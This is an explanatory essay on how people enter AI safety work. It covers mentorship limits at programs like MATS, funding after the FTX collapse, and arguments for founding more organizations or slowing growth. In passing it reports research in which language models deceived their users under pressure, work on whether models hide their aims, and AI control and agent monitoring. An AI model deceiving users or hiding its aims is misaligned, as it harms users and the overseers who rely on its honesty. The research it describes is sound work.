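# Whether AI safety needs more mentors, more organizations or fewer entrants

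## How people enter AI safety work and why places are short

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some people in the field run experiments on language models, others work on mathematical theory, and many advise governments or campaign. Since about 2022, far more people have wanted to join than training programs and employers could take, and people in the field disagree about the remedy. Marius Hobbhahn argued in a 2023 essay that AI safety needs more organizations. Others think the field is already growing too fast or recruiting too widely. Who is right depends a good deal on how newcomers learn the work and how much of the teaching only experienced researchers can do.

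The field is still small. In 2022 about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 300 of them in technical research. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, with some 600 in technical and 500 in non-technical work. Both totals are estimates, made by listing organizations and guessing how many staff at each work on the subject, and the bounds on the 2022 figure were 140 and 760. The 2025 count leaves out academics who study safety problems without using the label, and probably includes too many people at institutes where AI safety is one interest among several. Some of the apparent non-technical growth also comes from adding organizations to the list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, that existed in 2022 but were not counted then.

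Technical staff numbers have grown more steadily, by about 21 percent a year since 2010. On a base of 620 people, that means some 130 new posts a year, not counting replacements for those who leave. By comparison, a single research fellowship planned for 120 fellows in one summer, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

### Courses and bootcamps

A software engineer who wants to work on AI safety usually starts with a reading course, often from BlueDot Impact. This London nonprofit grew out of a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Most BlueDot students begin with *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Each session consists of three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call, in which about eight people discuss the material with a facilitator. The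 sessions cover how quickly AI might advance, what could go wrong and which strategies people have proposed. The course is free, and by BlueDot's own count it has trained 12,000 people.

A course like this grows by adding groups. BlueDot describes its facilitators as experts in AI safety, but their job is to lead a discussion of set readings, and BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator Training* covers the theory and practice of doing that well. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?* gives pay rates for an older, longer version of the course. One person could take up to ten groups, and each group after the first cost another £940. Some people facilitate as a part-time or full-time job. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance* advertises a post with five to ten groups of six to eight students, or 30 to 80 students for one member of staff. Local groups can also run the courses with BlueDot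 Impact's materials and templates. A reading course can run short of money or organizers, but it seldom depends on a particular researcher having time.

The engineer now has opinions about AI risk but no practice in working on it, and a bootcamp can provide some. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, scheduled its ninth course for October and early November 2026 in London, with room for about 30 people. Applicants needed to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Selection involved an application form, a coding test and an interview. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, participants build and train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and study interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a network. They then spend a week on reinforcement learning (training by reward), followed by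 a week on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. In the last week they do a small project, typically replicating a published paper.

Participants at ARENA spend most of the early days pair programming on structured exercises, with help from teaching assistants. They receive no stipend, but the organizers pay for travel, housing and food, so each place requires a bed, a desk and some of an assistant's time. These limits are fairly easy to loosen. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, teaches ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks in the Asia-Pacific region, for people who work or study full-time.

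Up to this point, facilitators can teach from readings and teaching assistants from solutions, because someone has already worked out the answers. The next stage is research, which has neither, so it needs a different kind of teacher.

### The fellowship

MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is a selective fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers. It has run since late 2021, and its mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, independent research groups and government institutes, according to MATS (2026). Applicants first choose a broad track, such as empirical research or policy, and then apply to "streams" within it. Each stream has one or more mentors and a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions and methods that can occupy a team for a year or more. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. It does not require prior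 experience in AI safety, so some people skip the course and the bootcamp.

Fellows then work 40 hours a week for ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, each on a research project. Midway through, they write a plan explaining which danger the project addresses and how the results would help, and at the end they present their work at a symposium. Those who do well can apply to stay on for another six to twelve months. Each place is expensive to fund. Fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort each received a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, which together come to about $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, meals and travel.

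Entrants also lose a lot of time between stages. Larkin (2026) points out in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that most programs run once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly. A missed deadline can therefore delay an entrant by half a year. Applications for the summer 2026 MATS cohort were due by 18 January, and the program began in June. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year, which shortens the wait but requires more from mentors.

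### What a mentor does in a week

A mentor is an experienced researcher who chooses or shapes a newcomer's project and supervises it. MATS expects mentors to spend at least one hour a week with each fellow. In one stream on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users, the mentor spends the hour going through the fellow's research log and giving general guidance, and also answers questions on Slack, usually within two days. Some mentors give more time. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, often get two or three hours a week. One mentor in agent foundations, a mathematical and philosophical study of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, meets each fellow alone for an hour and holds a two-hour group meeting. With four fellows, that comes to six hours of meetings a week, not counting time spent reading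 drafts and checking proofs.

Much of the mentoring work comes at the start, in deciding what the project will be. Some mentors assign a direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. Others propose several projects, or talk through the options, and settle on one by the second week. In a large shared stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch ideas at an opening session, and fellows get about a week to try them out. Whoever pitched a project usually becomes its main mentor and makes the decisions on its key milestones. Mentors also help choose the fellows, and their endorsement counts toward a place in the extension.

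A fellow may spend one working hour in forty with the mentor, but that hour matters because the other thirty-nine can easily be wasted. A capable programmer who is new to the field can spend three months on a question that another team has already answered, or on one whose answer wouldn't help anyone judge whether a model is safe. Someone with experience will often see the problem in the first week. When an experiment fails, a beginner may not be able to tell a bad idea from a bug, and so may give up too early or carry on far too long. An employer or grantmaker who has never heard of the entrant can also ask the mentor about them, while someone working alone has no such reference.

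Fellows' accounts partly support this. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 38 percent of them called mentorship the most valuable part of the program. The majority valued something else most, so the peers, the money and the office also count for a lot. Fellows also reported average gains, on ten-point scales, of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge and 1.35 in research taste, the ability to judge which questions and next steps are worth pursuing. The gap is modest and based on self-ratings, but it fits the idea that judgment takes longer to learn than facts do.

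MATS has tried to stretch its mentors' time by employing research managers, who meet most fellows weekly, help with stalled projects, and assist with planning and grant applications. Fellows can also tell them about problems they may not want to admit to a mentor, whose endorsement decides whether they get an extension. The median fellow in that winter cohort estimated that research management helped them get 10 percent more done, which is useful but far from enough to replace a mentor.

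In a BlueDot reading course, a facilitator who leads five two-hour calls for eight people gives each of them an hour and a quarter of live teaching in total. A MATS mentor gives each fellow at least ten to twelve hours, eight to ten times as much, and could otherwise spend that time on research. BlueDot's own teaching also becomes more individual when students move from readings to projects. It pays mentors on its technical project course for about five hours per session, four of which go to individual support. These demands on mentors' time are the reason for the claim that the field has a *mentorship bottleneck*, meaning that the time of people able to supervise newcomers limits its growth more than money or applicants do.

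### A job, a grant or nothing

After the fellowship, the engineer may get a job at a safety organization, an AI company or a government institute. A job requires a salary and a manager. The people qualified to manage a junior researcher are largely the same people who mentor fellows, so the shortage continues after admission to a program. Here, absorbing an entrant means providing a paid place with enough supervision for that person to do useful work.

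The second possibility is a grant for independent research. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, has supported MATS fellows who wanted to continue their projects. Making a grant is much quicker for a grantmaker than setting up an organization, and it suits researchers who already know what to do next. Those who don't know get money but no supervision. Otherwise, the engineer goes back to the old job or keeps applying while living on savings.

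### FTX and ChatGPT

Money seemed plentiful for most of 2022. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched that February, planning to give away at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. It had awarded $160 million by September (Fortune, 2022). Only part of this was for AI safety (a biotechnology start-up, HelixNano, got $10 million), but people planning a career or a new organization in the field could reasonably expect the total to grow. FTX and the fund both collapsed in November 2022.

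That same month, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and since renamed Coefficient Giving, paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" programs, which focused on the very long-run future and included AI risk. It honored its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants, most of them small. It also invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, but warned that its standard for grants would probably rise. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, gave several reasons for the higher standard: more projects were competing for its money, the fall in Meta's share price had hurt its finances, and spending had been rising as the community working on these causes grew. Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, and quoted his earlier warning that Open Philanthropy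 would have to fund a lower percentage of the opportunities it saw.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Over the following months, discussion of AI risks spread from specialist forums to newspapers and parliaments, and many more people began to ask how they could work on them, but the field had just become less able to fund them. In summer 2023, MATS could not afford to fill every place its mentors were willing to offer, so it had to ration fellows among them. For that cohort, at least, the limit was money rather than mentor time, which is evidence against attributing the whole shortage to a lack of mentor time.

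### Arrivals and places

The shortage can be measured as the number of people trying to enter in a year divided by the number of supervised places. A fellowship's yearly places equal the number of mentors, times the fellows each will take per cohort, times the cohorts each will supervise, unless funders will only pay for fewer. Ten mentors who each take three fellows twice a year provide 60 places. A third cohort adds another 30 if the same mentors agree to it and somebody pays. To add places, a fellowship has to raise whichever limit is lower, mentor capacity or funding.

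The field can add places for entrants by training mentors, freeing more of their time, or founding organizations that can employ and supervise newcomers. It can also reduce the number of entrants by recruiting more narrowly or advising people more frankly about their odds. Reducing entry doesn't by itself produce more research, so the case for it depends on the harm that surplus entrants cause or suffer. A third option is to change who enters. A student takes a supervised place, perhaps for years, whereas someone who has already run a research team elsewhere may need only a few months to learn the subject and can then supervise others.

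## The case for more organizations

Marius Hobbhahn wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs* in September 2023, about four months after founding Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them. He called the essay "certainly biased" for that reason, and he did stand to gain, since a funder who sees new organizations as cheap bets is more likely to fund Apollo. But he was also hiring at the time and reading applications that most of his readers would never see.

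### Good applicants and too few employers

Hobbhahn thinks a person who wants to do useful work should normally join an existing organization, learn from its senior staff and help it grow, but he considered AI safety in 2023 an exception. Apollo's applicants alone could probably have staffed a handful of new organizations. Many of those applicants could have worked at Google or Meta, or already did. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and training programs such as MATS and ARENA were also turning away people he thought somebody should clearly hire.

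He doubted that existing employers would grow fast enough to take these people. They were used to hiring staff who could contribute from the first day, whereas most industries expect little from new employees for a couple of months and treat training them as an investment. Independent research on a grant, the usual fallback, suits few people. Almost nobody with a family or an established career will accept the risk, and many people work better in a team. One commenter under the essay closely fitted this description. This commenter, a data scientist who had led a team, had spent a year and a half on independent alignment research while one safety group after another said no. The comment led to a job. That is only one case, but it suggests that part of the problem was that employers and applicants were failing to find each other.

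Hobbhahn argued that little is lost when a new organization fails, because most of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work or would have gone into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Even if more than half of the new groups closed, their people could take what they had learned to the survivors. He considered Redwood Research mostly a success, even though it grew quickly and then shrank, because it trained many good researchers. He wanted funders to offer a "starter package" for groups of up to five, at $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. Ten teams of five would cost $5 million to $15 million, at a time when he believed funders were giving AI safety high double-digit millions a year.

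This argument applies better to people nobody else would employ than to whoever leads them. If a researcher who supervises four people leaves to start a group, the old employer loses a supervisor at once, and the new group may need a year to become productive.

Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, and the high one those who could do so within half a year with decent mentorship. He said he had no solid method and hoped someone would make a proper estimate. He based his guess on Apollo's applications, rejections he had seen elsewhere, and conversations with people who were hiring. It is easy to count the same person several times this way, because an applicant whom six employers reject looks like six wasted applicants. The high figure also depends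 on a supply of mentors. If the field lacks mentors, most of those people could not have contributed within half a year, however many organizations existed.

### Tenfold every two years

In a passage he marked as speculative, Hobbhahn estimated how large the field should be. He assumed that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo space program about 400,000. If alignment is about as hard as those projects, the field has to grow by a factor of between 260 (130,000 divided by 500) and 4,000 (400,000 divided by 100). Hobbhahn chose a factor of 1,000, the middle of that range in orders of magnitude.

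Hobbhahn first took his deadline from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, whose median estimate for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) was about 2040. With roughly 15 years left, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years, or 58 percent a year. Hobbhahn preferred to plan for 2033 or earlier. He also wanted the first hundredfold growth within three to five years, so that people would have time to build expertise and take on research that pays off slowly. He therefore settled on tenfold growth every two years, which means more than tripling every year. Much of that speed comes from his wish to grow early, since growing a thousandfold in the ten years to 2033 only takes a doubling each year.

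Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth in four years, but probably not in two. The arithmetic therefore supports new organizations mainly for readers who share his two-year timetable, though he thought it unwise for anyone else to rely entirely on existing employers. At his preferred rate, a field of 300 people would have grown to 3,000 by September 2025, compared with an actual estimate of about 1,100, including policy staff.

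The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are poor benchmarks for AI safety. Most Manhattan Project workers built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had only several thousand staff. Using 5,000 workers instead of 130,000 reduces the factor to between 10 and 50. Most Apollo workers were employed by contractors, many of them making rockets, spacecraft and ground equipment, and AI safety has little comparable hardware to manufacture. Each project also had a definite thing to build and a single body in charge, so if anything they show what one very large organization can do and give little support for having many small ones.

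Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much work a field can do. Hobbhahn (2026) reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Safety researchers who can delegate on that scale need fewer colleagues, but the same tools also speed up the AI development they are trying to keep pace with.

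### Agendas, mentors and the few who matter

Some people told Hobbhahn that the field was short of good research agendas, and that more organizations would follow once it had them. He agreed that people with agendas were rare, partly because the big AI companies hire most of them. But he knew many people who had never led research but whom he would trust with an agenda for three to ten people. He expected them to make mistakes and improve. Until they had their own ideas, they could replicate published work, extend someone else's agenda, or take on projects that established groups wanted to hand off.

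A later critic noticed that this list leaves out time for understanding the problem and looking for a new approach. A group with six months of funding will avoid anything that might not work in six months. The critic thought such a group would need guaranteed funding for at least two years, which would cost much more than Hobbhahn's package.

Hobbhahn answered the objection that mentors are the bottleneck by saying that "great mentors don't fall from the sky." Every senior researcher started as a junior one, and he thought many fairly junior people would already mentor well because they had managed staff in another field or had good research instincts. Many capable mentors work at big AI companies, where they have excellent colleagues, plenty of computing power and little reason to spend their days on newcomers. Over several years, new organizations could plausibly give more people a chance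 to learn supervision by doing it. In its first year, though, a new group takes up senior researchers' attention, because somebody has to tell its inexperienced leaders when a project isn't working.

Others argued that a few exceptional researchers do most of the good and find jobs anyway. Hobbhahn answered that nobody can reliably identify them in advance, that they achieve more with a team around them, and that a skewed distribution gives no reason to stop at 500 people instead of 10,000. The last point is correct, but a skewed distribution gives no reason to go to 10,000 either. Whether the field should grow that much depends on how well employers choose. If they already hire the best applicants, the next thousand people will add less per person than the last thousand did, but if hiring is close to random, the next thousand will add about as much.

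### Groups that might do harm

New organizations could also speed up AI development. Hobbhahn thought funders might have become cautious because Open Philanthropy made a large early grant to OpenAI, which became one of the biggest AI developers. He answered that a group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a model near the frontier. He admitted that some safety research, including interpretability and building AI agents for tests, can also help developers. He proposed funding leaders with a record of caring about safety and having groups ask trusted outsiders before publishing anything risky. The $50 million threshold addresses the risk that a safety group becomes a rival developer, but a small company can also speed up AI development by selling useful tools to existing developers.

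One commenter worried about the number of independent groups, because if twenty of them come across a dangerous finding and each decides alone whether to publish, one misjudgment is enough to release it. The commenter wanted existing organizations to house new teams as subordinate units, with limited access to sensitive results. That would make leaks less likely, but a team that disagreed with its parent organization about what to study would have nowhere else to do its work.

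It would also require the parent organizations to grow, and another commenter explained why they often don't. This person had assumed that enlarging an existing group was obviously better, since it already has managers, payroll and an office, but changed their mind after talking to people who worked at several such groups. Large organizations are harder to manage, don't necessarily save much overhead and change direction slowly, and one team's mistake can damage the reputation of the others. Five groups of ten can avoid some of these problems, though each still has to find a director.

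### Who pays for a new organization

Cotra, by then the Open Philanthropy program officer responsible for technical AI safety grants, replied in the comments on the essay. She wanted to spend more and was open to funding some new organizations. But she was the only person there working mainly on technical safety grants, with one colleague due to join in October. She had started in November 2022 and spent her first months on applicants who had lost money in the FTX collapse. She had chosen not to open a general call for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

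Cotra also disagreed with Hobbhahn about the risk. Open Philanthropy had found that seed funding often led to complications that academic grants did not, particularly with younger founders, so it set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to retrain or do a PhD. She said she was very uncertain about this policy and that senior staff hadn't had time to settle it. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, added that even if donations to the fund doubled, it would probably support independent researchers and its existing grantees before most new organizations. Both funders leaned toward backing individuals, the arrangement Hobbhahn had called a band-aid. Cotra's answer also shows that a shortage of people experienced enough to judge research plans can leave money unused, just as it leaves fellows without supervisors.

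By 2026 founders had more places to ask for help. In *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) wrote that a lack of organizations was at least partly holding the field back, and announced a page of resources for founders on AISafety.com. That page, *Founder Toolkit*, lists 5050, a 12-to-14-week program that helps scientists and engineers build AI safety startups. It also lists the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund from the investor Menlo Ventures and Anthropic, though safety tooling is only one of the things it supports. Groups that want to remain charities can use fiscal sponsors, which are established nonprofits that receive a new group's donations and often handle its administration.

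Much of this help suits groups with something to sell. Luthien, a nonprofit that wanted to ship products for AI coding agents, decided to become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It had joined Seldon Lab, an incubator that required a for-profit structure, for January to April 2026. Luthien also complained that grants came too slowly and that it was still waiting for its tax-deductible status. A group working on mathematical theory has nothing to sell, so it can't avoid these delays by becoming a company.

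Charitable money was also available, but some of the largest sums went to groups with a track record. FAR.AI, an established research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The AI Safety Fund gave 11 recipients, including Apollo, a little over $5 million in total, or about $450,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A grant of that size would cover about a third of Hobbhahn's most expensive starter package.

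### Apollo since 2023

Apollo began much as Hobbhahn advised others to, with a small team, a fiscal sponsor and startup funding from Open Philanthropy. According to Apollo Research (2024), in its first year it produced a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in which language models deceived their users under pressure. It also published three papers on interpretability and set up a small policy team.

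Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. It explained that demand for its tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors offered more money than Apollo wanted to take in its first round. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board has only three seats so far, one of them held by such a director.

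Apollo Research has kept growing. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the company has a new office in San Francisco with three people, aims to have more than ten there by the end of the year, and plans to open another office in Washington. Apollo now sells Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and can block their actions. Its researchers have moved from testing current models toward asking whether future ones will hide their aims. In November Apollo published an account of a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months examining OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of its models.

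At least one group founded in 2023, Apollo, has become an employer and gained unusual access to a leading developer. But Apollo's founder wrote the essay, which makes it a poor sample, and nobody has published a matching list of the groups that closed. Apollo's success has also created a new difficulty, because it wants companies at the frontier of AI agent development among its first customers, and some of those companies build the models it evaluates.

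### Kidd's case for founders

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, took up the subject again in November 2025 with *AI safety undervalues founders*. He declared a conflict of interest, called the post hot takes with less evidence than he would have liked, and credited ChatGPT as coauthor. Hobbhahn had written mostly about applicants who lacked employers, whereas Kidd was more concerned that too few people were willing to become employers.

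Kidd reported that applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing 50 percent a year, while the number of people placed in research was growing only 25 percent. He wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 25 percent a year, it would be about six times larger. Tenfold growth would take 33 percent a year and hundredfold growth 78 percent, and he thought that only more founders and training programs could close the gap.

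Kidd gave several reasons why so few people start organizations. The people most worried about AI tend to be skeptical and cautious, and investors look for the opposite. Pay and prestige go to researchers. Grantmakers have also held back young organizations, sometimes deliberately. He asked career advisers to treat founding an organization as a standard option, and funders to issue calls for new organizations with examples of what they wanted.

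A critic commenting on the post replied that anyone who merely wants the field to grow should join Anthropic, DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can absorb plenty of people. The critic doubted that this would do the world much good, and argued that expansion had already lowered the quality of MATS fellows. The critic also thought that encouraging young people to found something would mostly produce companies that sell AI developers environments for training their models. Kidd knew of two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations promoting safety. The critic expected many more of these companies within a year or two, because the business had only recently become very profitable.

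Another commenter thought founding an organization was too hard for most newcomers. A junior researcher can defer to a mentor, but a founder has to decide every week what is worth doing and may never learn which decisions were wrong. The commenter struggled to think of a successful AI safety organization without at least one highly experienced cofounder. Kidd replied that he hadn't mainly been addressing junior people, and that someone good at operations could team up with someone good at research. That is sensible, but each pair still needs an experienced researcher, and the fellowships want those same people as mentors.

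Ordinary startups find out fairly quickly when they are wrong, because customers leave. A safety nonprofit can study an unimportant question for years if its funders like the work and AI researchers find it prestigious. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* recommends for-profit companies partly for this reason. But the market corrects only some mistakes. A company will pay for software that stops a coding agent from leaking passwords, but may never find out whether it would also catch a model that was hiding its intentions.

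Several people also expected new groups to copy old ones. One pointed out that the steps Kidd recommended, such as joining an incubator, circulating a pitch and talking to investors, all involve asking other people what they would support. Those people will mostly name problems that organizations already work on, so the founder ends up starting another company that tests models. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find neglected research, but it matters less if the aim is to employ some of the people Hobbhahn saw rejected. Another testing company can train newcomers as well as the first did, provided someone there knows how to teach them.

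## The case for slower growth and fewer entrants

People who want the field to grow more slowly make three claims. The first is that the field recruits more people than it has places for. The second is that some recruits end up in capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. The third, dilution, is that newcomers arrive faster than anyone can teach them, so the field's average judgment gets worse. The new organizations that Hobbhahn and Kidd want would help with the shortage of places. But even if every entrant had a job, some would still leave for capabilities research, and beginners could still outnumber the people they were supposed to learn from.

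### A memo from 2022

In early 2022 the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, wanted more people to join soon. Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, wrote that the team aimed to increase the number of people suited to longtermist work and was hiring so that it could spend more. (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people came to AI safety through it.) The team had also become more confident in its earlier grants because most recipients seemed to be bringing in promising people at a good rate.

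In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd blamed an influential 2022 memo for turning people against "mass movement building" by arguing that it would dilute the field. He did not name the memo or its author, and no public document clearly fits. The closest is *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community* (Habryka, 2022), a memo addressed to a private conference of people building the alignment and EA communities. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion forum LessWrong. His memo never uses Kidd's phrase and is more about trust than about researchers' ability, so Kidd may have meant a different one.

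Habryka compared the community to a startup, whose founders build up trust while the company is small and use it up as the company grows. Once FTX's money was visible, he thought, nobody could be sure whether a newcomer shared their goals or just wanted funding. He found it plausible that within five years many EA leaders would each be the target of someone working full-time to get money or status from them. He feared a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good from bad and the good sellers give up. Academics in competitive fields had told him that about half their lab's lunchtime talk was about impressing committees and getting posts. He concluded, very tentatively, that growth on this scale wasn't worth it, though he could see the appeal of using the money to attract far more of the world's talent.

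One reader of the memo compared growth to blackjack, because a community wants to grow as fast as it can without overshooting. Newcomers pick up knowledge and habits from the people already there, and they do so more slowly when there are many newcomers and few experienced people. If the community grows too fast, its average level of knowledge and habits falls and may not recover. If nobody leaves, a field growing 21 percent a year, as technical AI safety has, contains nearly five people with more than a year's experience for every newcomer. At the 78 percent a year needed for Kidd's hundredfold growth, there would be about 1.3. At Hobbhahn's preferred rate of tenfold every two years, newcomers would outnumber everyone else by more than two to one.

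A second reader asked why a falling average should matter if the total keeps rising. It may not matter for work that people do separately, since a weak paper doesn't make a good one worse. It matters more for things everyone shares, such as a forum, a reputation or the attention of a few grantmakers. The first reader answered that trust and discussion would dry up, and that the newcomers would build something different under the old name.

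MATS accepted part of this argument. It wrote in 2023 that slower, more careful research would be prudent if powerful AI were a long way off, because rapid growth carries risks. It wanted to expand partly because its managers expected powerful AI to arrive soon.

### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. It cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, and between 500 and 600 people used it in total. In January 2023 the staff told members that it would close in March. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains the internal messages explaining the decision.

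Habryka wrote that the office was worth running only if the community around it was roughly on track, and that he had come to doubt this. The FTX collapse had greatly reduced his trust, but he had written down most of his reasons before it, in October 2022. He no longer wanted to spend Lightcone's money and effort on things that "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate" whatever was nearby. A lack of jobs played little part in his reasoning.

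Much of his worry was about capabilities. People concerned about AI risk played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought the world might be better off without any of the three. He guessed that safety researchers' work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had made AI easier to sell and so attracted investment. He also thought that talking about the dangers of AGI had mostly made people more eager to build it. If he was right, though, the harm came mainly from founders, funders and established researchers, which is weak evidence about what another fifty junior fellows would do.

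He also had complaints about judgment. He believed that many people doing alignment research were mainly trying to make the subject look legitimate, and several promising researchers had told him they thought better away from Berkeley. He admitted that some of this might just be his discomfort at watching his social circle become more professional.

His colleague Ben Pace wrote that many newcomers seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among nice people. One person Pace interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were curious about a piece of research or trying to learn what the community rewards, because the questions sounded alike. Someone else had joined the office while searching for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", two early and influential alignment researchers, but knew little about Yudkowsky.

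Pace thought the office invested a lot in people before anyone knew them well. MATS fellows, for example, had come for two and a half months. He would have preferred a four-day workshop to get to know people and think with them, followed by a much larger investment in a few of the best. His model was AIRCS, a series of workshops that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, had used for recruiting. Lightcone could have hosted nearly twenty people for four days each in place of one fellow's full stay. But four days is very little time to judge a researcher. MATS reported a few months later that it offered an extension partly because even two months is sometimes too short.

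Neither of them gave up on field-building. Pace interviewed 16 of the office's users before it closed and came away more hopeful about doing something similar. Lightcone went on to open Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts events and charges for its use. Between 10 and 20 people, including Lightcone's staff, are based there permanently, whereas more than 100 had lasting access to the old office. Habryka later said charging had made relationships with users less sycophantic.

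The closure alarmed other field-builders. In the comments on *Please help me sense-check my assumptions* (Slattery, 2023), Yonatan Cale argued that a project that measures its success by how many people it adds is especially likely to do accidental harm. Slattery replied that plenty of equally well-informed people favored field-building, and that Habryka and Pace were probably thinking of recruitment without much supervision. He suggested giving each project expert advisers. Cale asked how he would choose them, since some apparent experts might be making things worse. Slattery's proposal would also take more time from experienced researchers, who already have little to spare.

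### What MATS said about places

MATS answered all three claims in a May 2023 post, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. On the shortage of places, it pointed out that alumni had already started three teams that were hiring, including Apollo. It expected the new public interest in AI to bring more employers and funders, and wanted competent safety researchers to be among their first staff. It also counted alumni who went back to universities or industry as successes if they did more relevant work there or gained skills a safety team might want later.

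Apollo is a good example, because a fellowship whose alumni start organizations that hire enlarges the field it sends people into. The point about returning to industry is weaker. Nearly everyone who spends a few years in industry gains some useful skill, so it would be hard for a fellow to fail by this standard. The point also leaves out what entrants give up, which can be a salary and a year or more of their career. But a shortage of places is the easiest of the three problems to address without slowing growth, since programs can tell applicants their odds before they quit their jobs.

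### Recruits who go into capabilities research

MATS answered the charge that it was supplying AI developers with staff by saying that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway. The typical fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10 percent of fellows were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly where people already worried about AI would see it, and paid much less than an industry internship to deter people who only wanted money. But if it recruits people who already care about AI risk, many of them would probably have gone into safety work without it, which reduces the credit MATS can claim.

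MATS also estimated that one more typical fellow working on safety is worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers work on things that hardly matter, such as image generation, and safety has more easy problems left. It argued that even if a cohort produced as many as five capabilities researchers, which it thought very unlikely, the rest would more than make up for them.

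Let *r* be the estimated number of extra capabilities researchers whose harm equals the good done by one extra safety researcher. Suppose a share *p* of a program's graduates go into capabilities and the rest work on safety. If each capabilities researcher does one unit of harm, the program does *p* units of harm and (1 − *p*) × *r* units of good per graduate, so it does net good as long as *p* is less than *r*/(1 + *r*). With *r* at 5, up to 83 percent of graduates could go into capabilities before the program did more harm than good. The limit is 91 percent with *r* at 10, 33 percent at 0.5, and 9 percent at 0.1.

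MATS based its ratio on typical capabilities researchers, but a former fellow who moves into capabilities work is unlikely to be typical, and is more likely to join a leading AI company than to work on image filters. Habryka also observed, when explaining the office closure, that people who think about AGI all day seem to be much better at bringing it closer than the average AI researcher. If a former fellow does ten times as much harm as the typical capabilities researcher, *r* falls from 5 to 0.5.

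Even then, MATS's own figures wouldn't show that the program did net harm. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs. Of the 72 who replied, one was working on capabilities and about 56 were working on alignment. For the program to have done net harm among these people, that one person would have had to do more harm than the 56 did good. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and people who had left safety may have been less inclined to. If all of the roughly 85 who didn't reply had gone into capabilities, the share of alumni working on capabilities would be about 55 percent, which is too high if *r* is 0.5 but acceptable if *r* is 5.

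The critics' case therefore depends on counting some safety work as harmful, as Habryka does. In the 2025 discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, he said that the field's growth was mostly sending talent to AI companies, where safety researchers come under pressure to understate the risks. He thought the open model Kimi K2 was about as well aligned as anything Anthropic was making, which would mean that Anthropic's large safety teams had achieved very little. Kidd didn't accept that this work was worthless and wanted more people doing it.

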